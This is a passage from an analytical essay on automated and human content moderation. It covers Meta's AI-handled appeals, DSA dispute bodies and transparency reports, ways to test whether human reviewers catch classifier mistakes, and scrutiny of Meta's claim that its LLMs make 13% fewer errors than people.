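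The comments can't show how often Meta disables accounts by mistake. The commenters chose to write in, the Board calls many of their reports anecdotal, and someone whom Meta had rightly banned for abuse material would also deny it. The comments are better evidence about the procedure, because even a rightly banned user would know if she received no explanation or if the refusal arrived in seconds.

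Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations to Meta. It wants platforms to let users give written reasons for an appeal, disclose the role of automation, and prioritise human review in "edge cases". It considers this especially important for violations so serious that a single one can end an account.

Having people review only "edge cases" is a weaker standard than having them review every complaint, and somebody has to decide which cases qualify. If software selects them by looking for doubtful scores, it will miss the mistakes it made with high confidence. A classifier might score a mother's beach photograph of her daughter 0.99 for child exploitation, and the case would not be selected for human review. Platforms should instead select appeals by the severity of the penalty, and have a person decide every appeal against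 a permanent ban for a single violation. This will be hard on reviewers, since some of those appeals will involve real abuse images.

### Who answered the appeal?

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Meta accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal a week later. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the case from the *New York Times*, describes the rejection as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

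Meta's spokesman replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. That may be true, but it doesn't address the appeals. Constantin also writes that Meta announced in March that AI would handle appeals, while Meta has publicly said that people make the final decision on disabled accounts. Both could be accurate if AI answers the first appeal and a person decides only at a later stage, but a user who is told that no further review is possible would never reach that stage.

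The timing of a reply doesn't reliably show whether a person reviewed the appeal. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that draws on Canadian press reports, describes a Toronto woman who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026 and learned within minutes of appealing that her case was closed. Software probably produced that answer, but a reviewer with thirty seconds per case could have been just as quick. Hanson's week-long wait doesn't show that anyone read her appeal either. A platform can make this clear by stating in each reply whether a person decided the appeal.

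Counts of such cases need similar caution. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries between January and June 2026. A subheading in Infobae's report attributes all 657 to Meta's platforms, but the text attributes 514 (78%) to them, which is the better figure to use. Repro Uncensored recorded 210 incidents on Meta in all of 2025, so the yearly rate has risen nearly fivefold. Part of that rise may be because more people have heard of the group and can report cases to it.

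The count also doesn't establish that all 514 decisions were wrong, or that AI made them. As Infobae notes, these are the incidents one organisation could document. The group had evidence of a reply in 98 of the 296 cases where people were known to have appealed, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of those replies. In the other 198 cases, people may have received no reply, or may not have told the group about one. At most, regulators can use the figures as a list of cases to ask Meta about, starting with the log of who or what decided each appeal.

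### Do users want a person or the right answer?

The petition and the comments to the Board leave little doubt that many banned users want to reach a person, but their reasons are less clear. SmarterArticles recounts the case of an Australian beautician who lost her business account after posting a video of herself with her daughter. Meta restored it only when a broadcaster asked about the case. She said a human reviewer would have seen that she wasn't exploiting children. She wanted a person because she expected a person to get it right, so she might not have cared who made the decision if software had restored her account within an hour.

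Others object mainly to not being given a reason. Without one, a user can't correct a misunderstanding, and a human reviewer who sends the same stock sentence as the software doesn't solve that problem. A 2021 study of AI in legal decisions, cited by Crootof and colleagues, suggests that having a human involved also matters in itself, but people may care less about this when the decision concerns a deleted comment rather than a prison sentence.

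Platforms can best judge whether their appeals process seems fair by asking users who lose, since almost anyone who gets their account back will be content with the process. In a trial, a platform could have reviewers decide all the appeals, then send some of the losing users a reply that answers their own argument and others a standard notice. If the first group found the outcome much fairer, the platform would know that its reviewers should spend more time on replies. If there were no difference, users' anger would probably have more to do with the decisions, and better wording wouldn't resolve it.

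### Taking the dispute outside the platform

Under Article 21 of the DSA, a user can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user chooses the body and pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision. Either side can still go to court.

These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions, according to Digital Policy Alert. That is well above the 30% for internal complaints, but the two rates cover different cases. People who go to an outside body are more persistent and probably have better arguments on average. The bodies also depend on users choosing them, which could make them a little generous. So the 52% doesn't mean platforms get half of their decisions wrong.

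Platforms can decline to follow a decision against them, so the figure doesn't mean that 52% of the users got their posts or accounts back, either. To judge what the bodies achieve, an outsider would also need to know what share of their decisions platforms carry out.

Outside disputes are also rare. If internal complaints were spread evenly over the two years, EU users made about 41 million in the same six months, or roughly 23,000 for every outside dispute. Outside bodies can't correct platforms' mistakes on that scale, but a platform could still learn from their rulings, because the bodies are independent of the staff and software that made the original decisions. If a body overturned most of the Polish-language removals it reviewed under one rule, the platform would have good reason to recheck a sample of the rest.

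Article 20(5) requires platforms to tell users about these bodies, and few users will find them otherwise. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so the DSA protects them. Meta's refusal included the sentence "You cannot request another review of this decision." If Meta told them nothing else about their options, it failed to mention their right to take the dispute to an outside body.

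## Testing whether human review corrects anything

Reviewers can have time, training and full authority and still miss most of the software's mistakes. A platform has to test them to find out whether this is happening, because accuracy and the override rate, the two easiest figures to collect, don't show how many of those mistakes reviewers catch.

Take 1,000 flags, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and give them to four teams.

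| Team | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | Override rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90% |
| Checks each post | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 91.5% |
| Checks each post but distrusts the software more | 60 | 60 | 12% | 90% |
| Overturns flags at random | 10 | 95 | 10.5% | 81.5% |

The first team's 90% accuracy comes entirely from the software. The second team catches 60% of the wrong flags but is only 1.5 points more accurate. The third also catches 60% but is exactly as accurate as the first, which catches none. The override rate is no better a guide than accuracy, because the second team overrides flags at the same rate as the team that picks them at random.

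A platform should instead report the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn and the share of right flags that they confirm. For the second team, these are 60% and 95%. The team prevents 60 wrongful removals and lets 45 violations stay up. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the platform has judged each kind of mistake to be. But calculating either share requires knowing which flags were wrong, and an ordinary queue doesn't show that.

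### Planted flags and blind second reviews

To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, a platform can add flagged posts to the queue for which it already knows the correct decision. For example, it might take a news report that quotes a threat, confirm with several experts that the report should stay up, and then flag it as a threat with a score of 0.94. A reviewer who confirms the flag has missed a mistake. Her decision must not affect the person who posted the report, so the system has to keep planted items separate from real ones in a way reviewers can't see.

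The platform should plant correct flags as well as wrong ones, or a team could get a perfect result by overturning anything that looks like a test. It also has to keep the share of wrong flags realistic. If a tenth of flags are normally wrong and the planted ones raise that to a third, reviewers will grow more suspicious and do better on the test than in their daily work.

The reporting experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues is a good model for such a test. Each participant saw ten harmless filler posts and two variants of the same illegal case. The groups with AI got correct advice on one variant and wrong advice on the other, in varying order. Because the two variants were so alike, a difference in results was probably due to the advice. A platform could plant two similar news reports and flag one as a threat and the other as spam. A team that catches only the spam flag, which is obviously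 wrong, isn't reading very closely.

Planted flags test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. To find others, the platform can give a random sample of finished cases to a second reviewer who sees neither the flag nor the first decision. The sample has to include confirmed flags, because the wrongful removals that the first reviewer missed are among them.

Second reviewers also make mistakes, which can greatly inflate the measured error rate. If 10% of first decisions are wrong and the second reviewer is right 87% of the time, the two will disagree on about 20% of cases, twice the real error rate. Taking the majority answer of three such reviewers would lower the apparent error rate to about 14%, assuming they make mistakes independently. Experts should therefore settle the disagreements before anyone counts them as errors. Even then, the platform will miss cases in which both reviewers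 made the same mistake.

### Measuring what the flag does to a reviewer

Neither test shows whether the software influenced the reviewer. To find out, a platform can compare decisions made with and without the software's output. It could randomly hide the flag and score from half the reviewers, mix in some unflagged posts so that they can't assume every post is suspect, and see which half confirms more wrongful removals.

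Alternatively, each reviewer can decide before she sees the flag and again afterwards. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses such a record of the person's own judgement to compare the final result with the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. But deciding first also gives some protection against wrong advice, so the test will make reviewers who normally see the flag immediately look more independent than they are.

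With both decisions on record, the platform can calculate two measures of appropriate reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restates them and explains that they cover only cases where the person's first decision differs from the software's, because when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

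Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Suppose a reviewer first judges the 1,000 posts without the flags. She recognises 800 of the 900 violations and clears 80 of the 100 harmless posts, so she is right 88% of the time. After seeing the flags, she corrects herself on 70 of the 100 violations she had missed, which gives an RAIR of 0.70. She still clears 48 of the 80 harmless posts she had cleared before, which gives an RSR of 0.60. If she changes nothing else, her accuracy rises to 91.8%, but the wrongful removals she approves rise from 20 to 52.

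The platform needs both numbers, because a reviewer who accepts every flag scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while one who ignores every flag scores the reverse. Simpler measures combine the two. The "switch fraction", the share of disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the software's answer, is 57% here, but it counts 70 good changes and 32 bad ones together. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes measures of how much people rely on AI, such as this one, from measures of whether they rely on it when they should. *Explain To Decide* (2023) warns that counting how often she follows correct advice is also misleading, because she may have reached the same answer herself. She confirmed 870 correct flags, but would have removed 800 of those posts anyway.

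*Explain To Decide* reports that in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct AI advice (RAIR), but had no significant effect on how often they kept a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong (RSR). If the same is true of moderation, a platform can't expect explanations to help reviewers resist wrong flags.

Both measures also leave out the 20 wrong flags that the reviewer agreed with from the start. Someone who barely understands the language of a queue could independently make the same mistake as the software on half of the wrong flags, keep their correct judgment on the rest, and still get a perfect RSR. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. The platform should publish RSR next to the share of all wrong flags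 overturned, which for this reviewer is 48%.

### How many decisions to check

The number of decisions a platform has to sample depends on the error rate it expects, *p*, and the margin it will accept, *d*. For 95% confidence, the usual formula is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, the platform needs a random sample of 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0004, or about 865 decisions. It needs that many for each language and rule it reports on separately, because a sample of 865 drawn from all decisions might include only five in Maltese. With 24 languages and ten rules, it needs 207,600 decisions. At two minutes each, checking them once would take 6,920 hours, the yearly work of between four and five people. A large platform can staff that. A small forum could settle for a margin of five points, which takes a random sample of 139 decisions.

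Measuring how many wrong flags reviewers catch takes far more work. If a tenth of flags are wrong, a random sample of 865 contains only about 86 wrong ones, and a catch rate of 60% based on those could be off by ten points either way. Getting within two points takes about 2,300 wrong flags. A platform would have to check about 23,000 random flags to find that many, which is much more work than planting them.

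Meta's moderation figures show why separate samples matter. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, so an overall accuracy figure would mostly describe spam. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company therefore measures accuracy for each type of harm before adding up the mistakes. Where it has too few samples, it uses the figure for the next broader group, which may make a small category look more accurate than it is.

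### Does Meta's AI make 13% fewer mistakes?

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the company's "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, as averaging about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. So roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook was wrong. This sounds much worse than Meta's statement that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content, because it counts errors as a share of removals only. The precision figure combines the work of software and reviewers, so it can't show which of them does better.

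Meta claims that its LLMs make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. The Decoder reports that the tests behind this claim date from after March 2026. An "error" might mean only a wrongful removal, or it might include missed violations, so the same two percentages could describe very different results. For example, if human reviewers face 1,000 violations, catch 800 of them, and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts, an LLM that catches 10% more violations catches 880. If errors are only wrongful removals, the LLM makes 87 and does better than the reviewers on both measures. If errors include missed violations, the reviewers make 300 and the LLM makes 261. The LLM misses 120 violations, so its other 141 errors are wrongful removals, 41% more than the reviewers make.

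Somebody also has to decide what the right answers are. Meta compares its models with its most experienced reviewers. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people label samples of removed content to produce its precision figures, sometimes with two people labelling the same item and a third breaking ties. These procedures are sensible, but all the labellers apply Meta's reading of Meta's rules. The models have learned from reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers habitually mistook a Palestinian idiom for a threat, the model may do the same, and a labeller with the same habit will mark the model's decision correct.

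Changes in labelling can change the measured rate of violations even when the actual rate stays the same. The measured share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed this to better reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. Meta has since said it will use AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models are used both to enforce the rules and to check the results, they may miss the same posts.

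If the people the LLMs outperformed were contractors with thirty seconds per post, the test may have measured the effect of their quota as much as their ability. A fair comparison would include reviewers who have enough time and can see the context, since platforms ought to be considering that alternative.

The average could hide weak results under particular rules as well as in particular languages. In March Meta said that, for adult sexual solicitation, its new systems caught twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If the 13% average includes that area, the average improvement elsewhere must be smaller, and people may still be better under some rules. Testing each language separately would take large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8.7% at the usual level of significance, a tester needs roughly 7,900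 decisions by reviewers and as many by the LLM. Meta can easily collect that many in English or Spanish, but would have to make a deliberate effort to do so in Balochi.

It is also unclear which model achieved the result. By June Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder, yet Meta was still quoting 13% and 10% in November. A platform has to repeat its tests after replacing a model, even though the new one could perform equally well. Infobae found no independent verification of either figure. Until Meta publishes its method, the claim justifies arranging an outside test but is a poor reason to dismiss reviewers.

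### What the DSA reports reveal

The DSA's transparency reports should allow some of that outside checking. In early 2026, large platforms published the first reports in a common, machine-readable format, covering the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the format makes it easy to compare platforms and to check the reports against the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection of the reasons platforms give for individual decisions.

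*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of eight social media companies' services. Each service had to state its automated systems' accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations that the software caught).

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
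| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Software could miss nearly half of all violations and still match Facebook's 100% accuracy figure. If 1,000 of a million posts are violations, software that removes 520 of them and 22 harmless posts has a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. It makes 502 mistakes, so its accuracy is about 99.95%, which rounds to 100%. Accuracy is this high mostly because almost all the posts are harmless.

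Snapchat's reported recall (95%), precision (94%) and accuracy (84%) can't all describe the same set of decisions. With 95% recall, the software catches 950 of every 1,000 violations and misses 50. With 94% precision, it also wrongly removes about 61 posts. That makes about 111 mistakes in at least 1,061 posts, so its accuracy must be at least 89%.

TikTok seems to have used an unusual definition of recall. Its recall figure is identical to the 93.8% of violating content that, according to Social Media Today, its automated systems acted on without human review in the same period. This suggests that TikTok counted only violations it had found by some means. A platform that missed half of all violations could still report excellent recall this way. YouTube's 0.15% probably reflects yet another definition, since its software would otherwise be almost useless. Comparing the services by these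 numbers would therefore be a mistake.

Language breakdowns are also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, which can't separate French from Dutch in Belgium. Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country.

The most serious gap for anyone assessing human review is that the records don't reliably show whether a person made the decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions in the Transparency Database as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but didn't mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. Many decisions are also missing from either the reports or the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on users' content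 on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contains about 170,000.

The reports are more useful on staffing. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* ("An idealised picture of transparency"), a Danish study of the reports, found that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest have no Danish-speaking moderators. Snapchat has 21 per million Danish users, while Facebook and Instagram share six. In *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, Drecksler (2026) cites TikTok figures for the first half of 2026 showing that it had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down 41% from October 2024, and that software alone removed 94.1% of the uploads it took down. TikTok's figures don't show whether the remaining moderators catch more or fewer mistakes.

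Platforms report reversals in about 30% of complaints, but these mostly concern restrictions that users objected to, so they reveal little about missed violations. Disputes outside the platform can help a little. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body, also accepts cases about potentially violating content that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

The accuracy figures in the reports describe only the software. Platforms don't have to report how often reviewers overturn its flags, how many wrong flags reviewers catch, or who decided which answers were correct. Regulators could close much of this gap by adding a few lines to the template for the number of decisions checked and the results of a blind audit for each language, with wrongful removals and missed violations listed separately.

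### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board asked for something similar within days of Meta's announcement in March 2026. Aswad and colleagues, the Board's co-chairs, called for regular audits based on how the models actually perform, and for independent oversight throughout the transition. They urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail, so the public could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also worried that LLMs would in effect decide what people may say without human rights at the centre of the process.

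On 1 October the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into LLM moderation, which will produce guidance for the whole industry. According to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board has had early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's system. The Board asked the public how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, how the models perform in languages with little training data, and how to test and audit them.

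In its response, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, described an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned "- 6 million" with a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A tester could pair that post with a parent's photograph of a lunch box and the same emoji. A system that removes both is reacting to the emoji regardless of context, while one that leaves both up has failed to detect the coded meaning. CyberWell also wants platforms to enforce their rules consistently in comments, usernames and audio, and on accounts with large followings, so an audit of ordinary posts alone would be too narrow.

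If its access extends to the test data, the Board could settle much of the argument about the 13%. It could have outside experts label a random sample in several languages without seeing the LLM's or the reviewers' decisions, then publish both kinds of error for each. It hasn't said it will do this, and because its access is confidential, it may not be free to publish the results. If it publishes only general principles, they would help companies design their systems, but a user in Karachi still wouldn't know whether Meta's LLM handles Urdu as well as the reviewer it replaced.
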